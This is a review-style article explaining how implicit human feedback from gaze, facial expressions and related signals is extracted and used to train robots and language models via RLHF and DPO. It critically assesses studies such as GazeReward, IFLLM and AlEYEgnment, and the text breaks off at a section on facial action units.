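# Implicit Human Feedback from Gaze, Facial Expressions and Physiological Signals, and the Confidence of the Models That Read It

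## From a reaction to a training signal

Implicit human feedback is information about what a person thinks of a machine's behaviour, inferred from their actions or bodily responses instead of from a rating. Researchers have inferred it from gaze, facial expressions and brain activity, and used it to train robots, game-playing programs and chatbots. Suppose a household robot is clearing a table while its owner watches. Its gripper hits a wine glass, which rocks but stays upright. The owner doesn't speak or press a button, but grimaces 0.8 seconds later, and the robot's camera records it. Before the robot can use this reaction to learn to hit fewer glasses, something has to turn the video frames into a training signal.

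### How machines learn from feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program is in some state (where the robot arm and the glass are), takes an action (move the gripper left), and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes it to increase the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the desired temperature and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random, but over many rounds it learns to switch it on when the room is cold.

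A thermostat's reward fits on one line. Nobody can write down the reward for clearing a table the way one household likes it, or for a helpful answer to a question. Engineers therefore use a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how good an output or action is. Its usual raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same request, with a label for the one the person preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard assumption that links such labels to rewards, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of outputs A and B, then

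P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels.

Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow requests, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version.

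Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that, under the drift penalty, the best possible policy for any given reward has a known formula. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward through the policy:

r(A) = β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] + a term that depends only on the request

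Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives answer A, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a quantity to minimise directly on the pairs, with A the preferred answer and σ the function that turns any number into a probability:

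loss = −log σ( β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − β log[π(B) / π₀(B)] )

In effect, training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

The grimace could be used at any of these points. It could be a reward of −1 attached to the knock, or one of thousands of labelled examples used to fit a reward model. DPO would also need something to compare it with, such as a second attempt at the same table in which the gripper cleared the glass and the owner's face stayed relaxed. The two attempts would then form a preference pair, though nobody asked the owner to compare them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) did something similar with chatbots in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They recorded mouse movements and webcam gaze while people read two answers side by side, predicted from the recordings which answer each reader preferred,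 and trained language models on the predictions with a variant of DPO.

### Why not simply ask

All of these methods need human judgements, and people volunteer few of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that 1–3% of chatbot users are willing to rate answers, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the company's chatbot messages received a heart reaction. Chang and colleagues note that asking for ratings frequently can leave users less satisfied.

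Giving feedback is even harder for people who are busy with another task. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, describes people playing a version of Space Invaders with a small robot beside them. They could give the robot positive or negative feedback but seldom did, because they were concentrating on the game. Constant reminders to give feedback would have annoyed them and perhaps disrupted their play.

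Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners whether or not anything learns from the scowl, so using it adds no work for them. They also expect reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret. Candon's experience supports this. She began her doctorate hoping to learn from implicit feedback alone, found it too hard, and now combines it with button presses, which suggests that reactions are better suited to supplementing ratings than to replacing them.

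### What counts as implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement a person gives deliberately, such as a rating, a button press or a choice between two outputs. Implicit feedback is information about a person's judgement that a system infers from behaviour or bodily signals the person did not give as feedback.

In everyday use, "implicit" has a broader meaning. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, observe that it can refer to a lack of intention, to attention in the background or to a lack of awareness. It helps to ask separately whether the person gave a judgement or the system has to infer one (explicit or implicit), whether the person meant the machine to take the signal as feedback (intended or unintended), and whether the person noticed giving it (conscious or unconscious).

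| Signal | Explicit or implicit | Intended as feedback to the machine | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up held out to the robot's camera | Explicit | Yes | Yes |
| Polite smile | Implicit | Usually not | Often |
| Complaint spoken to the robot | Explicit | Yes | Yes |
| Click on a link | Implicit | Sometimes | Yes |
| Grimace at the glass | Implicit | No | Perhaps |

A thumbs-up is hard to classify as implicit or explicit feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy built on a survey of 141 papers, classifies gestures and natural language as implicit because a statistical model has to interpret them. But it also defines implicit feedback by whether the person gives it deliberately, and a thumbs-up is as deliberate as a button press. Deliberateness is the more useful test, because the person's judgement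 is just as clear when software has to recognise the hand. The taxonomy treats intention as a separate dimension, with "none" as one of its values, and notes that implicit feedback need not be unconscious.

Candon is unsure how to classify speech, because a sarcastic "good job, robot" means the opposite of its words. The words are explicit feedback and the tone is implicit. If the owner had muttered the complaint to a friend in the next room and the robot's microphone had picked it up, the whole remark would be implicit feedback, even though the owner spoke consciously and deliberately.

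A polite smile is often a message too, but it is meant for the other people in the room and may not express any opinion of the robot. Clicks can also be deliberate messages. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that people clicked posts or skipped videos to influence what the platform would show them next. They call this intentional implicit feedback. An owner who knows that the robot learns from grimaces can likewise grimace on purpose to influence it, and Cui and colleagues list this among the risks of their method.

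Search engines and recommender systems have long used clicks as implicit feedback, and chatbot developers have extended the term to copied text and follow-up messages. Typically, the person acts for their own purposes and the system infers a judgement. But the term is now used loosely. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts a follow-up message as implicit feedback if it praises the answer, rephrases the request, points out an error or asks for missing information, although a user who writes that an answer is wrong has stated a judgement directly. Han and colleagues even call their heart emoji implicit, although a user adds it by holding a finger on a message and selecting it.

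Behavioural logs also show why the absence of a reaction is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user copies an answer only if they both liked it and were disposed to act, neither of which is directly observed. In open conversation people rarely copy anything, however pleased they are, so an uncopied answer is weak evidence of dislike. A relaxed face is similarly ambiguous, because the person may have been content or may have been looking at a phone.

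*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of how people convey their wishes to creative software, places embodied signals at the far end of the implicit range. A server log shows for certain that a click took place, so only its meaning is uncertain. With a bodily signal such as a grimace, a model also has to infer whether it occurred.

### From measurement to target and value

Metz and colleagues describe all feedback, explicit and implicit, with one function. A raw measurement m is whatever the interface or sensor records: a button state, a slider position, a stretch of video. The target T is the action, text or stretch of behaviour to which the feedback applies. The feedback value r is a number that expresses how good the target was. A translation function φ connects them:

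φ(m) = (T, r)

For a button, φ is close to the identity, φ(m) = m. A thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer is stored as −1, and the button's position identifies that answer as the target. A "bad job" button pressed while a robot is still moving also gives a value, but it doesn't identify the target. For a grimace, φ is a statistical model fitted to earlier recordings of people reacting to events. This is the extraction model, and every later step depends on it.

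In the glass example, the measurement is video. Cui and colleagues filmed their participants at 30 frames a second, and at that rate 24 frames separate the knock from the grimace. The extraction model has to find the face in each frame, measure movements such as a lowered brow or a stretched mouth, and distinguish them from talking, chewing and turning away. It also needs the robot's time-stamped log of actions, because the face doesn't show what the arm was doing.

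The training signal also needs a target, which is whatever the person is reacting to. The grimace comes 0.8 seconds after the knock. Suppose the robot stopped at 0.3 seconds and began to back away at 0.5. Backing away is then the action closest in time to the grimace, and attaching the −1 to it would teach the robot not to retreat from a glass it has hit. Attaching the −1 to the whole evening's work would penalise every careful movement along with the careless one. Metz and colleagues allow targets ranging from a single action to overall behaviour, so interpreting a reaction includes choosing the scale of its target.

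Subtracting a typical delay helps only a little, because reaction times vary widely. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) reports that people reacted, on average, within a second of an error starting. For errors they could see coming, the average reaction came 0.03 seconds before the error started, with a standard deviation of 2.38 seconds. An owner who watches the gripper drift towards the glass may wince before contact. The reaction may also have nothing to do with the robot. Candon shows audiences a clip of a player whose face turns confused and upset because an alien has just hit her ship and she has lost a life for the first time, though she appears to be reacting to something her computer-controlled partner did.

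The remaining step is to assign a value for how good or bad the event was. The glass survived, so the grimace might indicate a serious fault, a near miss or just dislike of the noise. A crude extraction model would output −1, 0 or +1, and a finer one would output a number on a continuous scale. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) reports that people respond differently to more serious errors, but it also warns that social signals without context produce false alarms. Even the sign of the value can be in doubt, since Cui and colleagues note that a smile may express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

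A model can get a reaction's target right and its value wrong, or the reverse. In Candon's clip, the displeasure was real, but the partner's conduct was the wrong target. If a model reads a frustrated smile at the knocked glass as approval, it has the right target but the wrong value. An extraction model can report its answer with an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right.

Cui and colleagues state the same problem in terms of probability. The person has a reward function that the robot cannot see. The probability of each reaction depends on that function, on what the robot did, and on everything else affecting the person at the time. The robot learns by inferring from the reactions the reward function most likely to have produced them. This requires the substantial assumption that reactions follow from what the person wants.

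### Three uses of the output

The most direct use of a reaction is as an evaluation, where the grimace becomes a low reward for the knock or marks the rejected option in a preference pair. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place objects while avoiding obstacles, with decoded brain responses as a frequent reward. The arm did much better than one trained on sparse rewards, and about as well as one trained on a dense reward.

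A reaction can also help a system identify which features matter, even when it shows neither approval nor disapproval. If the owner was looking at the rim of the glass before the knock, the reward model should probably give weight to the distance between gripper and glass, not to the pattern on the tablecloth. In the terms of Metz and colleagues, the target is a feature of the situation instead of a particular action. Gaze suits this use better than facial expression because it indicates a location. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that used readers' gaze to weight each word in training a language model, and other work that brought a model's internal attention closer to where people look.

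Finally, the output can serve as context about the person. Metz and colleagues give the example of thinking time, which may indicate how much someone knows about the task, and they count exhaustion as part of the state in which a person gives feedback. Such measurements change how the system should interpret other feedback, rather than producing a reward themselves. The system can use separate reward models for different groups of users, or one model that takes the context as an extra input. An owner who has winced at every clatter since dinner began is probably tired or sensitive to noise, so their grimace at the glass should count for less than the same grimace from someone who hadn't reacted to the rest of the clearing.

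## Eye gaze as evidence of preference

Gaze indicates the possible target of a reaction more directly than a grimace does, because people look at particular objects. It is harder to infer how they value those objects. Someone who stares at a wine glass may be admiring it, checking it for cracks or waiting for it to fall. Many attempts to infer preferences from gaze have therefore asked people to compare two pictures or two chatbot answers, so that the system only has to infer which one they prefer.

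### How a tracker estimates where someone is looking

A laboratory eye tracker usually sits below the screen and shines invisible near-infrared light at the viewer's face. The light makes a small, bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts in the camera image much more than the reflection does, so the offset between the two indicates the direction of gaze.

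Eyes differ in shape, and people sit at different heights and distances, so the tracker needs calibration before it can convert that offset into a position on the screen. The viewer looks at a series of dots whose positions the software knows, and the software fits a function from offsets to positions. In a simple version, with u and v as the horizontal and vertical offsets, the horizontal screen position is

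x = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃uv + a₄u² + a₅v²

and another equation of the same form gives the vertical position. Calibrating the tracker means finding the coefficients that best reproduce the known dots. This is a different matter from the calibration of a model's confidence, and a well-calibrated tracker can feed a badly calibrated model.

In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) calibrated their eye tracker on nine points and then tested the fit on seven others. The average error was 0.76 degrees of visual angle, or 8 mm on the screen at their viewing distance of about 60 cm. An error of that size hardly matters for telling whether someone is looking at the left or the right picture, but in a paragraph of text it can move the estimate to a neighbouring word or to the line below.

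An ordinary webcam has no infrared light, so it has no reflection to measure. Chang and colleagues used WebGazer, browser software that uses regression to predict gaze position on the screen from the webcam's image of the eyes. Participants calibrated it at the start of every session, keeping their heads inside a green box on the screen. The researchers required a calibration accuracy of at least 70%, to balance clean data against excluding people with poor cameras. They also used large type and wide line spacing so that errors would matter less. They don't report the remaining error in degrees, so readers can't compare it directly with the laboratory tracker's 0.76 degrees.

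### From gaze samples to features

The eye tracker in the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded 250 gaze points a second, while cheaper devices record 60. The eyes rest on one spot for a tenth of a second or longer (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade). People take in almost no visual detail during the jump, so software first has to group the points into fixations.

Papadopoulos and colleagues did this with the dispersion-threshold algorithm, which Salvucci and Goldberg described in 2000. It starts with a window of samples just long enough to count as a fixation. With a minimum of 100 milliseconds and 250 samples a second, that is 25 samples. It then measures how far the points in the window spread:

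D = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

If D is above the limit, here one degree, the eye was probably moving, so the algorithm shifts the window one sample later and tries again. If D is within the limit, the algorithm adds samples one at a time until D exceeds it. The samples before that point form one fixation. Their average position is its location, and the time they span is its duration. Suppose someone looks at a face in a picture for 240 milliseconds. The window grows from 25 samples to 60. The 61st sample, taken as the eyes jump away, pushes D over the limit, so the algorithm outputs a single fixation of 240 milliseconds on the face.

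The thresholds are a matter of judgement. A tight limit breaks one fixation into several when the signal is noisy, and a loose one merges fixations on neighbouring words. Other methods instead detect saccades, the jumps between fixations. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, smoothed the signal and treated any movement more than two standard deviations faster than average as a saccade.

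Each fixation must then be assigned to an area, which is simple for pictures but harder for words. Papadopoulos and colleagues used only three areas: the left image, the right image and the text prompt. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used character-recognition software to locate every word on a screenshot and assigned each fixation to the nearest word. Recorded gaze tends to drift up or down, which puts fixations on the wrong line. People reading English normally look back to the left when they start a new line, so the researchers treated a fixation on a different line but further to the right as drift and moved it back to the previous line. Readers also looked at a cross before each answer, and the researchers used the gap between the cross and the recorded gaze to correct the gaze data again.

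Researchers can then calculate features such as these:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Dwell time | Total time the eyes spend on an area |
| Revisits | How often the eyes return to an area after leaving it |
| Transitions | How often gaze moves from one area to another |
| First and last fixation | The area the person looked at first, and the one they looked at just before responding |
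| First fixation duration | How long the eyes rest on a word the first time they land on it |
| Total reading time | The sum of all fixations on a word, including later returns |
| Go-past time | Time from first landing on a word until the eyes move beyond it to the right |
| Backward saccades | How often the eyes jump back to text they have already passed |

An extraction model uses these features as inputs, but even the simplest of them must be interpreted with care. Readers in OASST-ETC never fixated on about half of the words in the answers they had to judge, so a word without a fixation isn't necessarily one the reader missed.

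### Attention and approval

All the features in the table measure attention. People look for a long time at things they enjoy, but also at things that are confusing, alarming or slow to read. The direction of the relationship between looking time and preference varies between studies.

OASST-ETC recorded the eye movements of 24 people who read two answers to each request one after the other, rated both and picked the better. The 360 requests and 720 answers came from OASST1, a public collection of chatbot conversations with human ratings. Words in rejected answers received slightly more reading time, more fixations and longer first fixations than words in preferred answers. The differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation, and rose to about a quarter for total reading time and number of fixations on answers where all the readers agreed.

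Two features of the study weaken the interpretation that bad answers take more effort to read. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues sorted the answers by the labels in the original collection, not by the choices of the people whose eyes they tracked, so the result relates how people read the answers to what a different group preferred. The preferred answers were also much longer, and people may skim a long answer, which would lower the time per word whatever they thought of it.

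Research on grammar supports the link between long fixations and reading difficulty. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) summarises several decades of reading experiments in which people fixated longer on ungrammatical passages and jumped back to earlier text more often. Serious errors disrupted reading at once, while milder ones had a later and smaller effect.

He and colleagues asked 38 students to read pairs of short texts by language models, about 65 words each, and say which they preferred. Texts with higher quality scores received more gaze time per pixel of screen but less total fixation time. They also drew more backward saccades, which reading researchers usually take as a sign of difficulty. The researchers had predicted that better texts would get less time per pixel, because fluent text is quick to read. They attributed the opposite result to deeper engagement and counted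 it as support for their hypothesis. If a result and its reverse can both confirm that gaze reflects quality, the hypothesis explains little, and a system trained on one kind of text could easily get the direction of the relationship wrong on another.

A model can still use such features by learning from examples whether each one correlates positively or negatively with preference. He and colleagues trained a small reward model on the pairs where readers had a strong preference, about 30% of the data. With text alone, it picked the preferred text 60.1% of the time. Adding time per pixel and total fixation time raised this to 63.9%, a gain that was only just statistically significant.

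Some systems use gaze only to show a learner which parts of a scene or text matter, not to infer approval. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) describes a question-answering model whose developers used gaze data to mask its attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each word gets. It also covers a system that answers questions about pictures using the regions people had looked at.

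### Choosing between two pictures

It is easier to tell whether gaze indicates liking or disliking when a person has to choose between two options shown together. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed 30 people 60 text prompts each, with two AI-generated images side by side below each prompt. Participants pressed an arrow key to choose the image they preferred, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The resulting 1,800 choices have the same format as the preference pairs that developers collect for image generators. The researchers had filtered out images with severe faults, so most pairs differed only subtly. There was no time limit, and the average choice took 11 seconds.

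The experiment tested for the gaze cascade, which Shimojo and colleagues reported in 2003. Just before people choose between two things, their gaze drifts towards the one they are about to pick. Papadopoulos and colleagues aligned all the trials at the key press and divided the preceding four seconds into 33-millisecond slices. For each slice, they calculated how much of the time spent looking at either image went to the one the person eventually chose. This share stayed close to 50% until about a second before the key press, then climbed to roughly 80% by the key press. Nearly all participants showed the pattern.

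The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, to predict the choice. They always tested it on people whose data it hadn't seen in training. The results depended heavily on one feature:

| Features | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Last fixation only | 76% |
| All 23 gaze features | 75.1% |
| All except the last fixation | 67.6% |
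| First fixation only | About 50% (chance) |

The last fixation therefore predicts preference as well as all the other features combined. It is also the least useful feature for implicit feedback, because it is defined only when the person makes an explicit choice: it is the fixation just before the key press that ends the trial. If someone glanced over two pictures and moved on without pressing a key, a system couldn't identify which fixation to count as the last. When someone does press a key, that already records their choice, so the system doesn't need to infer it from gaze.

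The 67.6% is the better guide to what gaze reveals before the decision. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 61.2% to 74.0%, so the signal is real but could be quite weak. The underlying differences are also small: on average, people looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, and returned to them 3.3 and 2.9 times respectively. These gaps look large statistically because the researchers first averaged each person's 60 trials, which removed most of the noise. In a single trial, a difference of 0.17 seconds is weak evidence of preference. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it premature to train reward models on gaze without explicit labels.

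Gaze can also influence choice. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which steering people's attention changed what they picked. Some of the extra time people spent looking at the chosen image may have helped produce the preference. If so, an interface that draws the eye to one side will bias both the gaze and the choice.

Gaze was more promising as a sign of how sure people were of their choices. A preference pair records which image someone chose but not their confidence in that choice. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to separate high-confidence choices from the rest. Always guessing "uncertain" would have been right 55.0% of the time. Accuracy was 58.1% using response time and 66.1% using the number of times gaze switched between the images. Using all the gaze features together gave 62.4%, which was worse than using switches alone.

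People who take longer have more time to switch between images, so the researchers also checked the switching rate. It was 0.38 switches per second for low-confidence choices, 0.34 for medium and 0.31 for high, so people switched more frequently when they were unsure, as well as taking longer. The advantage of switches over response time is smaller on another measure, how often the model ranks a random confident choice above a random uncertain one. Switches scored 0.70 and response time 0.66. Response time therefore provides much of the same information, and measuring it doesn't require a camera.

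The gaze cascade, by contrast, hardly varied with confidence. At the key press, gaze was on the chosen image 78% of the time for low-confidence choices and 82–84% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the cascade indicates which image a person will pick but not how much they prefer it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using gaze switches to identify uncertain labels, then giving those labels less weight in training, removing them or getting a second opinion. Gaze would then supplement explicit ratings rather than replace them.

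### Reading chatbot answers in front of a webcam

Chang and colleagues tested gaze under conditions closer to everyday use. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 question-and-answer interactions from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Working on their own computers, they picked a topic they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions. In about half of the tasks, two language models answered side by side and the worker marked the better answer. The website recorded the mouse position and estimated gaze position ten times a second, including which character of the answer each was on.

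The layout affected gaze considerably in the recordings. Workers read the left answer faster than the right one. They concentrated on the opening words of the right answer and on text slightly further down in the left one. Mouse and gaze moved together on long answers, because workers had to put the pointer in the text box to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. An extraction model has to separate these effects from preference.

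For each side, the researchers calculated features such as how far into the answer the worker got, how long they spent there and where they were at different stages. They tried to leave out the periods when workers were marking their preference or typing the next question. A random forest, a model that averages many small decision trees, then predicted which answer the worker preferred. The task was hard because all the answers came from capable models and the workers were not experts. Models given only the text scored about 55%, little better than chance. The random forest reached 64.2% with the best features from mouse, gaze and answer length.

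The way the researchers chose those features probably inflates that figure. They evaluated the model by five-fold cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the 695 comparisons, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every comparison had been used as a test. But they had first trained a random forest on all the comparisons and kept the 50 features with the highest weights, so the test comparisons influenced the choice of features. For example, the time spent looking at the left answer in the seventh of twenty time windows might correlate with preference in this dataset only by chance. That feature could be kept partly because the correlation also holds in the test comparisons, and it would then appear to predict preference in them.

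Without this selection, the same random forest got 60.7% using all the features. The evidence therefore supports a gain of five or six points over text alone, with up to three or four more in doubt. Some of the extra could be real, because dropping useless features often helps a model trained on a few hundred examples. Repeating the selection within each training portion would show how much. The description of the folds also doesn't mention keeping each worker's data in one fold, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did. Because 27 people did 80% of the tasks, the model may have been tested on people whose habits it had already learned.

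The researchers next used the random forest's predictions as preference labels and trained eight small language models on them with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, scored answers to 300 further questions from 1 to 10. The gain is the average difference from the same models before preference training:

| Source of the labels | Accuracy at predicting preference | Quality gain after training |
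|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.122 |
| Gaze but no mouse | 60.9% | 0.111 |
| Mouse but no gaze | 62.7% | 0.345 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.189 |
| The workers' stated preferences | – | 0.108 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. Gaze without the mouse was no better than text alone, and adding gaze to the mouse roughly halved the benefit. Chang and colleagues attribute this drop to the model with both signals fitting noise in the webcam gaze, especially on long answers. The mouse accounts for the near tripling of the improvement that they correctly report for implicit feedback. The two labelling models also rank differently by accuracy and by the quality of the language models they produce, so predicting preferences more accurately doesn't guarantee better training.

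In the last row, the random forest's labels trained better models than the workers' stated preferences did, even though the random forest was itself trained on those preferences. The two sets of labels were used differently. The DPO variant gives more weight to labels to which the random forest assigns high confidence, but the workers' choices had no confidence scores, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them. The comparison shows that confidence scores may be valuable, but not that mouse movements represent people's wishes better than their stated choices do.

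The random forest gave gaze much more weight on short answers, where nobody has to scroll, than on long ones. This fits the explanation that the mouse does well on long answers because scrolling shows how far someone has read. Gaze might be more useful with a better camera, but for now a company that wants implicit feedback on long chatbot answers has little reason to turn on the webcam. Gaze recordings can also reveal information about a person's health or identity.

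### Gaze predicted from the text

Recorded gaze is hard to get, so several groups use predicted gaze instead. A model trained on published gaze recordings of people reading sentences can estimate how long a typical reader would look at each word of a new text. It needs no camera and can process millions of answers that nobody has read.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) introduces GazeReward, which feeds predicted gaze measures to a reward model. A gaze predictor processes the request and the answer and outputs up to five reading measures for each word or part of a word. A small neural network converts these measures into vectors of the same length as the reward model's text vectors. The system then either adds the two sets of vectors or places the gaze vectors in front of the text vectors. Training proceeds as usual, with the Bradley-Terry formula and human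 preference pairs, while the gaze predictor stays fixed.

The researchers tested three base models on two collections of preference pairs. These are the best results among the configurations they tried:

| Base model | OASST1: text only | OASST1: with predicted gaze | HelpSteer2: text only | HelpSteer2: with predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
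| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The paper's headline gains of more than 10% are relative. A rise from 53.3% to 62.4% is a relative gain of 17% but only nine percentage points. On RewardBench, a separate test for reward models, the Mistral version rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so almost half of that gain only brought the model up to chance.

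Improvements across three models and two datasets are unlikely to be luck, but it is less clear that gaze caused them. The version with gaze also has some extra parameters and receives an additional description of the text from another trained language model. The paper compares it only with a reward model that has no additional input. Replacing the reading measures with equally detailed but meaningless numbers would show how much the gaze itself contributes.

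Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, took the idea into the reinforcement learning stage. They first used a GazeReward-style reward model to train a chatbot. They also tried something new with an ordinary reward model. Such a model gives one score to a whole answer, so the chatbot doesn't learn which words earned it. Their method divides the score among the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces, according to predicted reading time. If R is the score for the answer and tᵢ is the predicted reading time of token i, that token receives

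rᵢ = R · exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ)

The shares add up to R, and tokens that readers look at for longer get larger shares. The gaze model predicts that readers give the most attention to verbs and nouns and very little to words like "to" and "the".

Both methods sped up training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A Llama-based model converged in 41 steps without gaze, 28 with the gaze-aware reward model and 22 with the divided reward. A Mistral model took 53, 29 and 31 steps, respectively. A separate reward model scored final quality about the same in every case.

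Here too, the role of gaze is uncertain. Galliamov and colleagues mention earlier work that sped up training without human gaze, by distributing the reward among tokens according to a reward model's own attention. They compare their method with a single reward for the whole answer, but not with that earlier scheme or with equal shares for every token. Their formula may produce nearly equal shares. The average gaze scores they list are 0.27 for verbs and 0.04 for words like "the". If reading times enter the formula on that scale, a verb gets only about 1.26 times as much reward as "the". The formula also gives more reward to words that hold the reader's attention, so if one confusing phrase slows the reader down in an otherwise good answer, that phrase receives the largest share.

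AlEYEgnment comes closer to isolating the contribution of gaze, and it mostly uses real recordings. Kiegeland and colleagues (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, had already combined eye tracking with DPO to control the sentiment of generated text. Bondar and colleagues applied the combination to grammar. Their data come from 38 people who read 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with each person seeing only one sentence of a pair. To the ordinary DPO loss they add a term based on how differently people read the two sentences:

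loss = DPO loss + α · cos(h₁, h₀) · ‖g₁ − g₀‖

Here h₁ and h₀ are the language model's internal representations of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence, and their cosine is close to 1 when they are similar. The vectors g₁ and g₀ contain gaze features from a reader of each sentence, ‖g₁ − g₀‖ is the distance between them, and α sets the strength of the term. The loss is high when the model represents two sentences as nearly the same although people read them very differently, so training pushes those representations apart. The label specifies which sentence is better, while the gaze distance, which has no sign, indicates only how big the difference is.

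The researchers then asked the model to judge new sentences, without any gaze data, and repeated the training with parts of the method removed:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model | Accuracy on sentences similar to the training data | Accuracy on dissimilar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO on text only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the cosine but no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
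| DPO with recorded gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| DPO with counts of eye movements, averaged over readers | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| The same with predicted gaze for 30 more pairs | 76.2% | 73.5% |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse, probably because 153 pairs are too few. About half of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from the cosine alone, which pushes the two representations apart by the same rule for every pair. The other half, between four and six points, appeared only with recorded gaze. Multiplying by the gaze distance also changes the overall strength of the term, so this second half may not come from the gaze information itself. Shuffling the distances among the sentence pairs would control for this. Still, the result is better evidence that gaze contributes than either experiment that used only predicted gaze.

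Predicted gaze added almost nothing in this experiment. The test was weak because it had only 30 extra pairs and used a predictor that produces eye movements but no durations. However, the result agrees with OASST-ETC (Lopez-Cardona et al.). When that study repeated its analysis with predicted reading measures, the difference between preferred and rejected answers shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant for answers on which all readers agreed.

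For learning what one particular person wants, predicted gaze has a more basic limit. The predictor sees only the text, so its output f(text) can't contain anything about the reader that the text doesn't. In terms of probability,

P(preference | text, f(text)) = P(preference | text)

Two people with opposite tastes get identical predicted gaze for the same answer. Predicted gaze reflects general knowledge about how people read, gathered from other readers, so it isn't implicit feedback from the user. That knowledge can still help a reward model that has only a few thousand preference pairs to learn from. It should help less as models and datasets grow, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues propose testing larger models and datasets next.

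Learning about an individual reader requires gaze data from that reader. Chang and colleagues plotted ten randomly chosen reading sessions and found that they differed sharply, with frequent jumps back and forth. Some workers read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer. A predictor trained on the typical reader smooths out these differences, which might have indicated what each person thought of the answer.

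## Facial expressions and head movements as rewards

A person's face can show whether they liked what just happened, which their gaze rarely reveals. In several early systems, people were told to make expressions on purpose, which made their faces easier to read. Later systems have tried to read the faces of people who weren't given such instructions, with more modest results.

### From video to movements

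Most of these systems describe a face by its movements. Many use the Facial Action Coding System, a scheme from psychology that breaks an expression down into facial action units, each the movement of one muscle or a small group of muscles. It doesn't specify what the movements mean. Unit 4 is a lowering of the brow and unit 20 is a stretching of the lips, so the owner's grimace at the wine glass might combine the two.

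OpenFace, a free toolkit common in this research, finds the face in each frame and marks points, called landmarks, along the brows, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. It then uses the shape and appearance of the face to estimate how strongly each of 17 action units is active. It also estimates head pose, which is the head's position and how far it has turned or tilted.

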